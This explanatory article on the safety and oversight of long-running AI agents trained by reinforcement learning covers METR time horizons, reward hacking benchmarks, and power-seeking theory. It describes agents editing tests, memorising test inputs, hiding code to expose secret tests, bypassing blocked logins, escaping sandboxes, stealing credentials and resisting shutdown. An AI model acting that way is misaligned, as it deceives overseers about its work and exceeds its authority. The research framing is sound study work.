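# The safety and oversight of long-running AI agents trained by reinforcement learning

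## What these agents are and what their horizon means

A long-running AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that works towards a goal in a real computer system for hours, days or weeks with little or no human help. It acts through tools such as a command line or a web browser, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. Companies use these agents to write and repair software, run machine-learning experiments and operate business applications. Developers train the underlying models partly by reinforcement learning (RL), a trial-and-error method that makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

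The safety problems grow as tasks get longer. A score can reward something other than what the designers intended, and the difference can matter more in a long task. An agent with a distant goal may find access, money or freedom from interference useful along the way, almost whatever the goal is. A small early mistake can spoil all the work that builds on it. Supervision also gets harder because a person cannot check thousands of actions one by one. Researchers and developers have responded with monitoring, ways of tracing failures after the fact, and proposals to limit how long agents act alone, what they can access, and how far ahead training teaches them to plan. Judging these problems and responses requires knowing what "long" means, but the usual term, "horizon", has at least three meanings.

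### The agent loop

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a program called a scaffold, which gives the model tools and manages its exchanges with the computer. Claude Code and Codex are two scaffolds that appear in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page regularly updated by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

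Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find out why the nightly sales report comes out empty. The scaffold passes the request and a description of the available tools to the model. The model writes its reasoning and then a command, such as one that prints the report program's log. The scaffold runs the command and appends the output to the text. The model reads it, finds a failed database login, reasons again and issues the next command. This continues until the model writes that the job is finished or the run reaches a limit on time or text length. The full record of observations, reasoning, actions and results is called the trajectory.

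*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) divides a model's output into text, which leaves the outside world unchanged, and actions, which either fetch information or change something. The distinction matters for safety because a model can correct a wrong sentence in the next line but may be unable to undo an action such as deleting a database.

The model's parameters normally stay fixed during a run, so any information it uses about the job so far has to be in its input text. A long run exceeds the maximum length of that text, called the context window. Scaffolds commonly handle this in two ways. When the record nears the limit, the scaffold can have the model summarise the work so far, drop most of the old record and continue from the summary. The agent can also keep notes in ordinary files (what it has tried, what remains to do) and read them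 back later. Either method lets a run continue for as long as someone pays for it, but the agent then relies on its own account of the earlier work. If the shop owner said at the start that nobody may touch the live database, and the summary omits this, the agent will continue without that instruction unless the scaffold repeats it separately.

### Reinforcement learning

RL theory describes the same loop in symbols. At step t the world is in a state s_t, which in the example consists of every file, process and account on the shop's server. The agent sees only part of it, the observation o_t, perhaps the last forty lines of a log. It takes an action a_t, and the world moves, with some randomness, to a new state s_(t+1). The policy, written π, is the rule that maps what the agent has seen to its next action. In a language-model agent the policy is the model itself, and training changes its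 behaviour by adjusting its parameters.

After each action comes a reward r_t, which is just a number. The scheme that Zhang and colleagues give for agents has a reward for completing the task, optional smaller rewards for progress along the way, and zero at every other step. One attempt at a task is an episode, and the return adds up the rewards over the episode:

G = r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + … = Σ γ^t r_t

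Training aims for the highest average return, where the return is a weighted sum of rewards. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward k steps away has weight γ^k, and over an endless future the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ). RL researchers call this total the effective horizon because it is roughly the number of steps over which consequences still carry weight. With γ = 0.9 it is 10 steps, with γ = 0.99 it is 100, and with γ = 0.999 it is 1,000.

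The discount factor γ strongly affects how much a distant reward counts. If a task's only reward, worth 1, comes 200 steps after the first action, its value at that action is 0.82 with γ = 0.999 and 0.13 with γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.9, its value is less than a billionth, and it would have almost no effect on what the agent learns about that action.

Rewards lose weight gradually with distance, and a reward exactly at the effective horizon still counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. The horizon is measured in steps, and a step can be a command that takes a second or an experiment that takes a night, so the same γ can correspond to minutes or months of real time. When developers train without a discount (γ = 1), the horizon extends to the end of the episode, since no reward arrives after it.

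Before RL, developers train a language model to imitate a vast body of text, and often then on worked examples by people. In earlier chatbots, each RL episode ended after the model received one prompt, gave one response and got one score. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, this is a decision problem with a horizon of a single step.

Training on agent tasks stretches the episode to many steps. The developer assembles a large collection of tasks, each with its own computer environment and an automatic grader. For a programming task the grader may be a set of tests that the finished code has to pass; for a mathematics problem it may be the known answer. The model attempts each task several times in separate copies of the environment, and because it picks its words with some randomness, the attempts differ. The grader scores each one. An update then shifts the model's parameters towards the attempts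 that scored better. In REINFORCE, the 1992 algorithm from which many current ones descend, the update is an average over attempts of

(R_i − b) × ∇ log π(actions in attempt i)

where R_i is the score of attempt i, b is a baseline for comparison, and the last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make those actions more likely. Say eight attempts at a task produce two passes, scored 1, and six failures, scored 0. With the group's average of 0.25 as the baseline, each pass gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The update makes everything in the two passing attempts more likely and everything in the other six less likely.

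If a passing attempt took 300 actions, of which forty were useless and one was reckless, a single score at the end reinforces all 300 equally. Over very many attempts, the reinforcement of useless actions tends to cancel out, because they also appear in failed attempts. But the gradient estimate from any one batch is noisy; Zhang and colleagues list high variance first among REINFORCE's drawbacks. Longer episodes make it harder to work out which action earned the score. The grader also checks only what its designers thought to check, so an agent can earn a high score in a way they did not intend, which is called reward hacking.

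### Three meanings of "horizon"

Time horizon measures an agent's ability, as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Run length describes how someone uses the agent, as the number of actions it takes or the clock time that passes without human intervention. Planning horizon is how far into the future consequences count, either in the objective that training optimises or in the goals the agent actually pursues. The effective horizon 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor, is nominally the planning horizon of the training objective.

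An agent's run length can be much longer than its planning horizon. Imagine an agent that answers a company's support tickets. It works for a week without human intervention, closing 2,000 tickets with about ten actions each, so its run length is a week, or about 20,000 actions. In training, however, each ticket was a separate episode that ended once the grader had scored the reply, and the next episode began from a clean start. The reward never favoured an action for its effect on later tickets. Such training gives the agent no reason to write a help page that would shorten next week's queue, or to flatter a manager who might otherwise switch it off. Its planning horizon, as far as training set it, is therefore about ten actions.

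Running for a week is little evidence of an agent's time horizon. If the agent handles 2,000 tickets in that week, and each would take a person ten minutes, it has done a ten-minute task 2,000 times. METR similarly treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated, because the problems could be split among many workers. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that can be understood only from the earlier work.

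The ticket agent's training signal has a short horizon, but the model may not have learned exactly what that signal rewarded. Before any RL, it learned from human writing, which is full of long-term plans, and an instruction to "improve customer satisfaction this quarter" could lead it to make such plans. The length of a training episode is therefore fairly good evidence of how far ahead an agent looks, but not a measurement of it.

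### How METR measures time horizon

Time horizon is the only one of these quantities with a widely used measure. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on a collection of tasks. The original 170 tasks ranged from picking out a shell script from four file names (three seconds) to making a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster (eight hours). One in between, writing a program that converts data from one format to another by inferring the rules from examples, took 56 minutes. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful human attempts, an average suited to quantities that vary by multiples.

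Agents then attempt the same tasks, currently six times each. Reviewers look for reward hacks before the results count, and each attempt ends up as a success or a failure. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length:

p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. Fitting the curve gives β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. If β = 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula reduces to h/(h + t). An agent with a four-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates, and in the 2025 data the 80%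 horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. METR found that on tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limits, describes an agent's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour the agent can replace with a 50% success rate. It is not the time an agent can work unattended, though people often read it that way. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, mostly because they take fewer actions. This can make oversight harder, because a supervisor may have only hours to follow work that would have taken a person days.

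METR's human completion times are also biased, because its testers start each task without prior context, as a new hire or a freelancer would. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some repairs from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. An hour of work by METR's measure may therefore take someone who knows the system only three to twelve minutes.

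### The November 2026 figures

By early 2026, agents were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the collection to 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer, though METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Within weeks, even the larger collection had too few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR researcher, put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

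*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of results on 20 November. The new collection has much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year.

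| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | – | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| o3 (2025) | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about a work week | – | Faisal |

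The table's rows come from three different task collections, so it is better for comparing orders of magnitude than exact ratios. Horizon growth has also sped up. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, or slightly more than threefold growth per year. Using the January 2026 tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

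In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. The growth rate is more sensitive to the choice of tasks. METR's January revision alone shortened the post-2023 doubling time from 165 days to 131.

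Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, and found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the earlier growth was thus less impressive than it looked, but this is no reason to discount the recent gains, which lie well beyond the flat stretch. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that horizons in real workplaces are far shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

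The November results were weaker on work that calls for judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that none was useful. METR's own rating, as Faisal quotes it, was slightly more favourable. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

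The training method is a likely explanation. RL needs a grader, and automatic graders exist for code and mathematics but hardly for choosing a promising research question, where judging the choice may take months and experts may disagree. The lack of a grader also makes such work hard to test, so a benchmark made of checkable tasks will tend to overstate the abilities of models trained on that kind of task. METR still has few judgment tasks, and they do not yet support an estimate of how fast models are improving at them.

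## How agents learn to satisfy the reward instead of the task

Even where an automatic grader exists, it measures something narrower than what the developer wants. Suppose the shop's empty sales report is used again, as a training task. The developer wants agents to repair the program so that the owner gets correct figures every night. A score that measured exactly this would be the true reward, R. Nobody can compute R for thousands of training attempts, so the developer writes a test that runs the program and awards 1 if it finishes without an error and the report has at least one row. This score is the proxy reward. An agent that repairs the database login earns 1, and so does an agent that makes the program copy out an old report. The training update depends only on this score, not on R, so it makes both solutions more likely.

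The proxy reward and the true reward often rise together at first, because doing the task is the easiest way to earn the proxy. They diverge when the agent finds an easier way. In a well-known early case, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups, which earned points, instead of following the course. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept climbing, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have seen steady progress.

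### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues asked when a developer could optimise a proxy with no risk of this. Write J(π) for the value of a policy π, meaning its average return. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.

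Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic (1 point) above cleaning the other two rooms (0 points), though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen, because the kitchen is worth no more to the owner than either rewarded room.

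That result depends on the robot either cleaning a room or not, and it can fail if the robot cleans rooms with some probability. If the robot cleans the attic 60% of the time and nothing else, it earns a proxy reward and a true reward of 0.6 each. If it cleans the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen always, it earns a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy higher, even though its true reward is lower.

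The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. If the set of policies contains an open set (roughly, some policy together with all slight variations of it), an unhackable proxy must rank every policy in the set exactly as the true reward does. The only exceptions are trivial cases in which one of the rewards gives all the policies the same value. This is because a policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Each reward function therefore points in one direction in the space of those frequencies. When two reward functions point in different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises the value under one and lowers it under the other, and an open set contains policies that differ by such a change. The theorem still applies if we consider only nearly optimal policies, because those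 also contain an open set. Finite sets of policies allow imperfect but unhackable proxies, as with the robot that either cleans or does not. But a language-model agent picks its words with some randomness, so it is closer to the case the theorem covers.

We can infer much less from the theorem about what will happen in a given training run. It proves that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that training will move from one to the other, and it counts any loss of true reward, even a millionth of a point. The definition is also symmetric, so it includes policies with a low proxy score and a high true value, which training is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues give the example that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition closer to practice.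 It calls a proxy hackable if the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than an ordinary starting policy, such as typical human driving. Experiments are needed to find out how often agents do worse in this way.

### What a longer task changes

When an agent receives a reward only at the end of a long task (a sparse reward), it is hard to work out which actions led to it. RL researchers call this the credit assignment problem. If an agent does mostly honest work but also alters the tests, and the tests then pass, training reinforces both the work and the tampering. Over many attempts, training reinforces the tampering more, because it appears mostly in attempts that pass, while honest work also appears in attempts that fail.

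Sparse rewards also favour shortcuts by making honest success rare. An agent that gets each stage of a task right 90% of the time finishes honestly in 12% of attempts if the task has 20 stages, and in 0.5% if it has 50. An exploit that targets the grader directly may need only three steps, and at the same reliability it works 73% of the time however long the task is. If the agent tries the exploit in 1% of attempts whether the task has 20 stages or 50, exploits make up 6% of all passes on the shorter task and 59% on the longer one, so training on the longer task mostly reinforces cheating.

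Exploiting the reward can take much less work than doing the task. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, found that attempted exploits used between 5% and 45% as much text as honest attempts at the same task. Developers can reduce the problem by adding smaller rewards for milestones, so that honest work earns reward sooner. However, each milestone needs its own check, and each check is another proxy that the agent could exploit.

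Long tasks also produce more work than anyone can grade in full. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 30 programming tasks, from a data-format parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). Agents could see and run tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests checked the features in combination. For a database, the visible tests checked joining, grouping and filtering one at a time, and the hidden tests used them in a single query. The written specification already required everything the hidden tests checked.

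Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew with the size of the program. For tasks under 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 percentage points. For those over 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. Instead of writing a compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Giving the agents more rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap.

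Zhao and colleagues overcount reward hacking by attributing the whole gap to it. Code written without gaming the tests can also fail when its parts have to work together, and weaker models had larger gaps, which fits a lack of skill at least as well as it fits gaming. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Still, the result shows that feature-by-feature tests become a worse proxy as programs grow, because a developer who trained on the visible tests would reward the memorised table as much as the sound compiler.

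A developer who assembles thousands of training environments will accidentally include a few that are impossible to solve honestly, because the expected answer is wrong or a file is missing. Every honest attempt at such a task scores 0, so any attempt that passes must use an exploit. If one attempt in a group of eight passes, and the group's average score of 0.125 is the baseline, the exploit gets a weight of +0.875 and each honest failure gets −0.125. An agent that stops and reports the broken test also scores 0, so the update discourages reporting too.

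An agent is also more likely to find an exploitable flaw the more attempts it makes. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of finding one, the chance of finding one within 20 attempts is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%, and within 2,000 attempts it is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. A developer who tries out an environment 20 times before training will therefore probably miss a flaw that the agent will probably find over 2,000 training attempts.

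After an agent first finds an exploit and is rewarded for it, the training update makes the exploit more likely. Suppose the chance starts at 1 in 1,000 per attempt and doubles with each rewarded exploit. The first exploit then takes 1,000 attempts on average, the second another 500 and the third another 250. After about 2,000 attempts, the agent is exploiting the flaw more than half the time. Half of those attempts come before the first exploit, which helps to explain why hacking can seem to appear suddenly. Longer runs probably also raise the chance of finding an exploit on each attempt. *SWE-Marathon* points out that agents have hours to inspect files, tests and leftovers of the grading program, and several of the exploits it recorded took 30 to 40 steps or more to build.

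### How often current models hack

An agent can pass a test without doing the task, so some of the clearest measurements of cheating use tasks with no honest solution. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written description. In some tasks they changed one expected answer, and in others they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents to follow the description and not to change the tests, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

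When one expected answer in each task had been changed, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of repairs to real, multi-file software projects and 2.9% of short, self-contained problems. The agents had more tools in the larger projects, so the difference is not due to size alone. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote an object that counted as equal to anything, or a function that gave a different answer the second time the test called it.

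Models released in 2026 still learn to satisfy the reward instead of the task. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports hacking rates on impossible coding problems of 45% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview, with no instruction against hacking. METR (2026) found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the secret tests contained. The cheating made the model's time horizon almost impossible to measure. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

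OpenAI tested for this tendency on some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark, where an agent must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string. It planted a second string in the surrounding test system that was easier to reach but plainly outside the task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, never did so, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs.

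Other tests give far lower rates. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted known flaws in 21 games so that a program could detect each exploit automatically. It found that a model's hacking in one setting did not predict its hacking in another, which helps to explain why rates vary so much between tests. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) extended the method to 89 coding environments. No single number describes how prone a model is to hacking. The highest rates come from tasks that researchers chose for being very hard or impossible, so they are poor estimates for everyday work but better evidence about long and difficult work, where agents get stuck more often. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which draws on METR's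 own tests and on incidents that companies reported to it, similarly concludes that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish the work or appear to.

Agents cheat in ordinary use too. The research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and judged this behavior severe in nearly 2% of them (cited in Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Machine Intelligence Research Institute).

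Researchers have not settled whether more capable models hack more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally do, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models. The studies measure different things, and a stronger model can both write better honest code and find exploits that a weaker one would miss.

### From hacking to other misbehaviour

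Reward hacking can lead to misbehaviour beyond the particular exploits that training rewarded, which makes it more than a problem of quality. Anthropic reported this in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. As Rogero recounts, models that learned to hack also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, none of which the hacks required. Further training on human ratings removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who checked the model only in conversation would have thought the problem solved.

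A later Anthropic experiment made the training more realistic. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues used large-scale RL to train a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments from Anthropic's real training that they knew were hackable. They wanted to approximate the model that a developer who didn't try to prevent hacking would get. They then put the model, named Hacker-Opus, into simulations based on recent security incidents, including the July 2026 attack by OpenAI models on the AI company Hugging Face.

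Hacker-Opus broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it did so after describing those systems as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when a grader would give that advice a high score. The checkpoint its training started from never made an unauthorised attack.

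Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader or no reward to gain from misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current episode. The lack of sabotage differs from the 2025 result, so how far hacking spreads to other misbehaviour seems to depend on details of the training that nobody has identified. Such a model is hard to catch because ordinary alignment tests contain few obvious graders.

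Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind the real incidents. The starting checkpoint is a useful control, but it had also gone through less RL of every kind, so comparing against it cannot by itself show whether the reinforced hacking caused the damage or whether a similar amount of RL with sound graders would have caused some of it.

The most successful remedy in the 2025 work is called inoculation prompting. During training, the developer tells the model that reward hacking is acceptable. If the model then hacks, it is following its instructions, so training does not reinforce disobeying them. This kept the hacking from spreading into other misbehaviour much better than ordinary safety training did. Researchers do not understand well why the method works, and later work has found gaps in it. It also does not make the rewarded solutions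 correct. A model trained this way on the sales report may stay honest in other tasks without having learned to repair the login.

### How far better graders and instructions help

If careless engineering causes this behavior, fixing the graders and telling agents not to cheat should eliminate it. Instructions are the easier fix to try, and researchers have measured their effect on several kinds of impossible task.

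| Impossible task | Model | Hacking rate with weak or no instruction | Rate with a stricter instruction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short coding problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Short coding problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Repairs in large projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Repairs in large projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% | Zhong and colleagues |
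| Coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Tasks on a computer screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 31.6% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Tasks on a computer screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% | *Reward Hacking* |

The drop from 92% to 1% was measured on short problems. In large projects, which are more like the work of a long-running agent, GPT-5 still cheated more than half the time when given the same kind of instruction. Opus 4.6 hacked more on screen tasks when told not to. In a 2025 METR experiment that Rogero reproduces, 80% of attempts involved hacking with the original prompt. The rate was still 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and it rose to 95% with a request to use only methods the designer would have intended.

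Letting agents end an attempt by flagging the task for a human reduced cheating more than telling them not to cheat. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents this option, cheating in large projects fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but changed much less for Claude Opus 4.1. In training, flagging would need its own reward, at least on broken tasks, or agents would learn not to do it. That reward would be a new proxy, since an agent could then flag tasks that are merely hard.

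Better graders also reduce cheating, but they have drawbacks. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored performance on those tasks, though agents could still cheat in subtler ways. *Reward Hacking Is Swamping Model Intelligence Gains* (Jain, 2026), a report from the coding-tool company Cursor, compared scores on a standard coding benchmark with scores under stricter controls. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 91% to 82%, so part of its apparent skill had come from access to known fixes.

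*SWE-Marathon* provides the best evidence that graders can withstand hacking. Agents attempted exploits on 15 of its 20 audited tasks, and none of the exploits earned any reward. If training graders were that good, there would be no successful hacking to reinforce. But people had carefully audited those 20 tasks, whereas RL for agents uses large collections of environments. The paper also cites a survey of five other agent benchmarks in which more than 15% of tasks had graders that an agent could hack. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked one route to leaked answers, agents tried other commands to get around it.

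GPT-6 Astra's score of zero on the planted-target test is the most hopeful evidence that changing the training itself can work. OpenAI says that it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions wherever they arose in training, and that it built no training environment to copy this test. The improvement therefore seems to have carried over to an unfamiliar situation. In another test, which blocked the agent's work with a warning such as a denied login, Astra still looked for a way around the block in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that the planted-target test covers only two services, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

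A low rate of observed cheating can also mean that a model has learned to avoid detection. For this reason, METR wrote in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol that it might become more concerned if later models showed far less cheating. It treated Sol's open cheating as partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something more serious. Penalties create the risk of hidden cheating because they too depend on a proxy. Training can penalise only the cheating that the developer detects, so agents that cheat undetected score well, as do agents that stop cheating.

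## Why longer planning can favour gaining power

Administrator rights, money, computing time and staying switched on help an agent with almost any task, unlike reward hacking, which exploits a flaw in how a particular task is scored. Researchers call these instrumental goals because they are useful for what they make possible later. Power-seeking means acquiring resources, access or freedom from interference for that reason. It usually sets the agent back at first and helps it later, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans.

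Suppose the shop's agent earns a reward of 1 per step for repairing reports. It could instead spend 20 steps, earning nothing, on getting administrator rights that would let it earn 1.25 per step from then on. In a task of T steps, this detour pays if

1.25 × (T − 20) > T

which is true only when T is more than 100. In an endless task with discount factor γ, the agent earns 1/(1−γ) without the detour and γ^20 × 1.25/(1−γ) with it. The detour then pays only if γ^20 is more than 0.8, so γ has to exceed about 0.989, an effective horizon of roughly 90 steps. An agent with a shorter horizon does better to leave the rights alone, even if nobody has forbidden them.

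Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that highly capable agents would tend to seek power for reasons like this, and Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual form in 2012. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate goals raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples include self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, self-improvement and acquiring resources.

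The thesis combines the claim that power is useful to an agent with the prediction that the agent will seek it. The prediction needs more support, because an agent might not notice that power would help, might not plan far enough ahead to benefit from it, or might give more weight to an instruction not to seek it.

### A theorem about power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the claim about usefulness into mathematics. They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many possible reward functions:

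POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*_R(s, γ) is the highest return the agent can get from state s under reward function R, and E averages over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control the reward of its current state. The factor in front converts the remaining total into a weighted average per step.

In a simple example, an agent can either let someone switch it off permanently or keep running. If it keeps running, it can choose one of three projects on the next step and stay with it forever. Each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1. The POWER of being off is 0.5, the average of a single draw, while the POWER of running is 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

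Turner and colleagues study what most goals favour by taking a reward function and rearranging its rewards among the states in every possible way. The example has four final states: "off" and the three projects. If their rewards all differ, "off" has the highest reward in a quarter of the arrangements. An agent that cares only about the long run should therefore avoid being switched off in the other three quarters. Staying on is usually better because it leaves more outcomes available, even if the agent has no survival instinct.

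Their main theorem generalises this to agents that maximise average reward over an endless future, the limiting case γ = 1. Such an agent can ignore rewards along the way, because only the states it keeps returning to affect the average. Suppose relabelling the states turns one set of these long-run outcomes into part of a larger set, and neither set overlaps with the remaining outcomes. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, a single outcome that rules out all the others. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour not dying immediately, although most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

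The planning horizon matters because the extra outcomes lie in the future. With γ = 0, an agent looks only at the next state's reward, and "off" is as likely to have the higher one as "running". If the projects are k steps beyond the "running" state, and all rewards are random as before, the share of reward functions that favour staying on is

1/2 + γ^k/4

This is close to 75% for a far-sighted agent and close to 50% for a short-sighted one.

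The theorem assumes a finite world that the agent can fully observe, and a policy that is exactly optimal. A language-model agent on a company's servers does not meet these conditions, though Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalise. They also conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking would disempower other agents.

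A bigger obstacle to applying the theorem is that it weights every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Most rearrangements of the sales-report reward would favour something absurd, such as leaving the log file half deleted. Developers choose rewards with a purpose. Turner and colleagues accept that this is relevant information, but add that rewards which avoid bad power-seeking may be hard to specify. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect the problem from a goal that nobody has chosen carefully, but not a probability that a particular trained agent has such a goal.

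### Taking control of the reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent that maximises reward would try to seize control of the process that delivers it.

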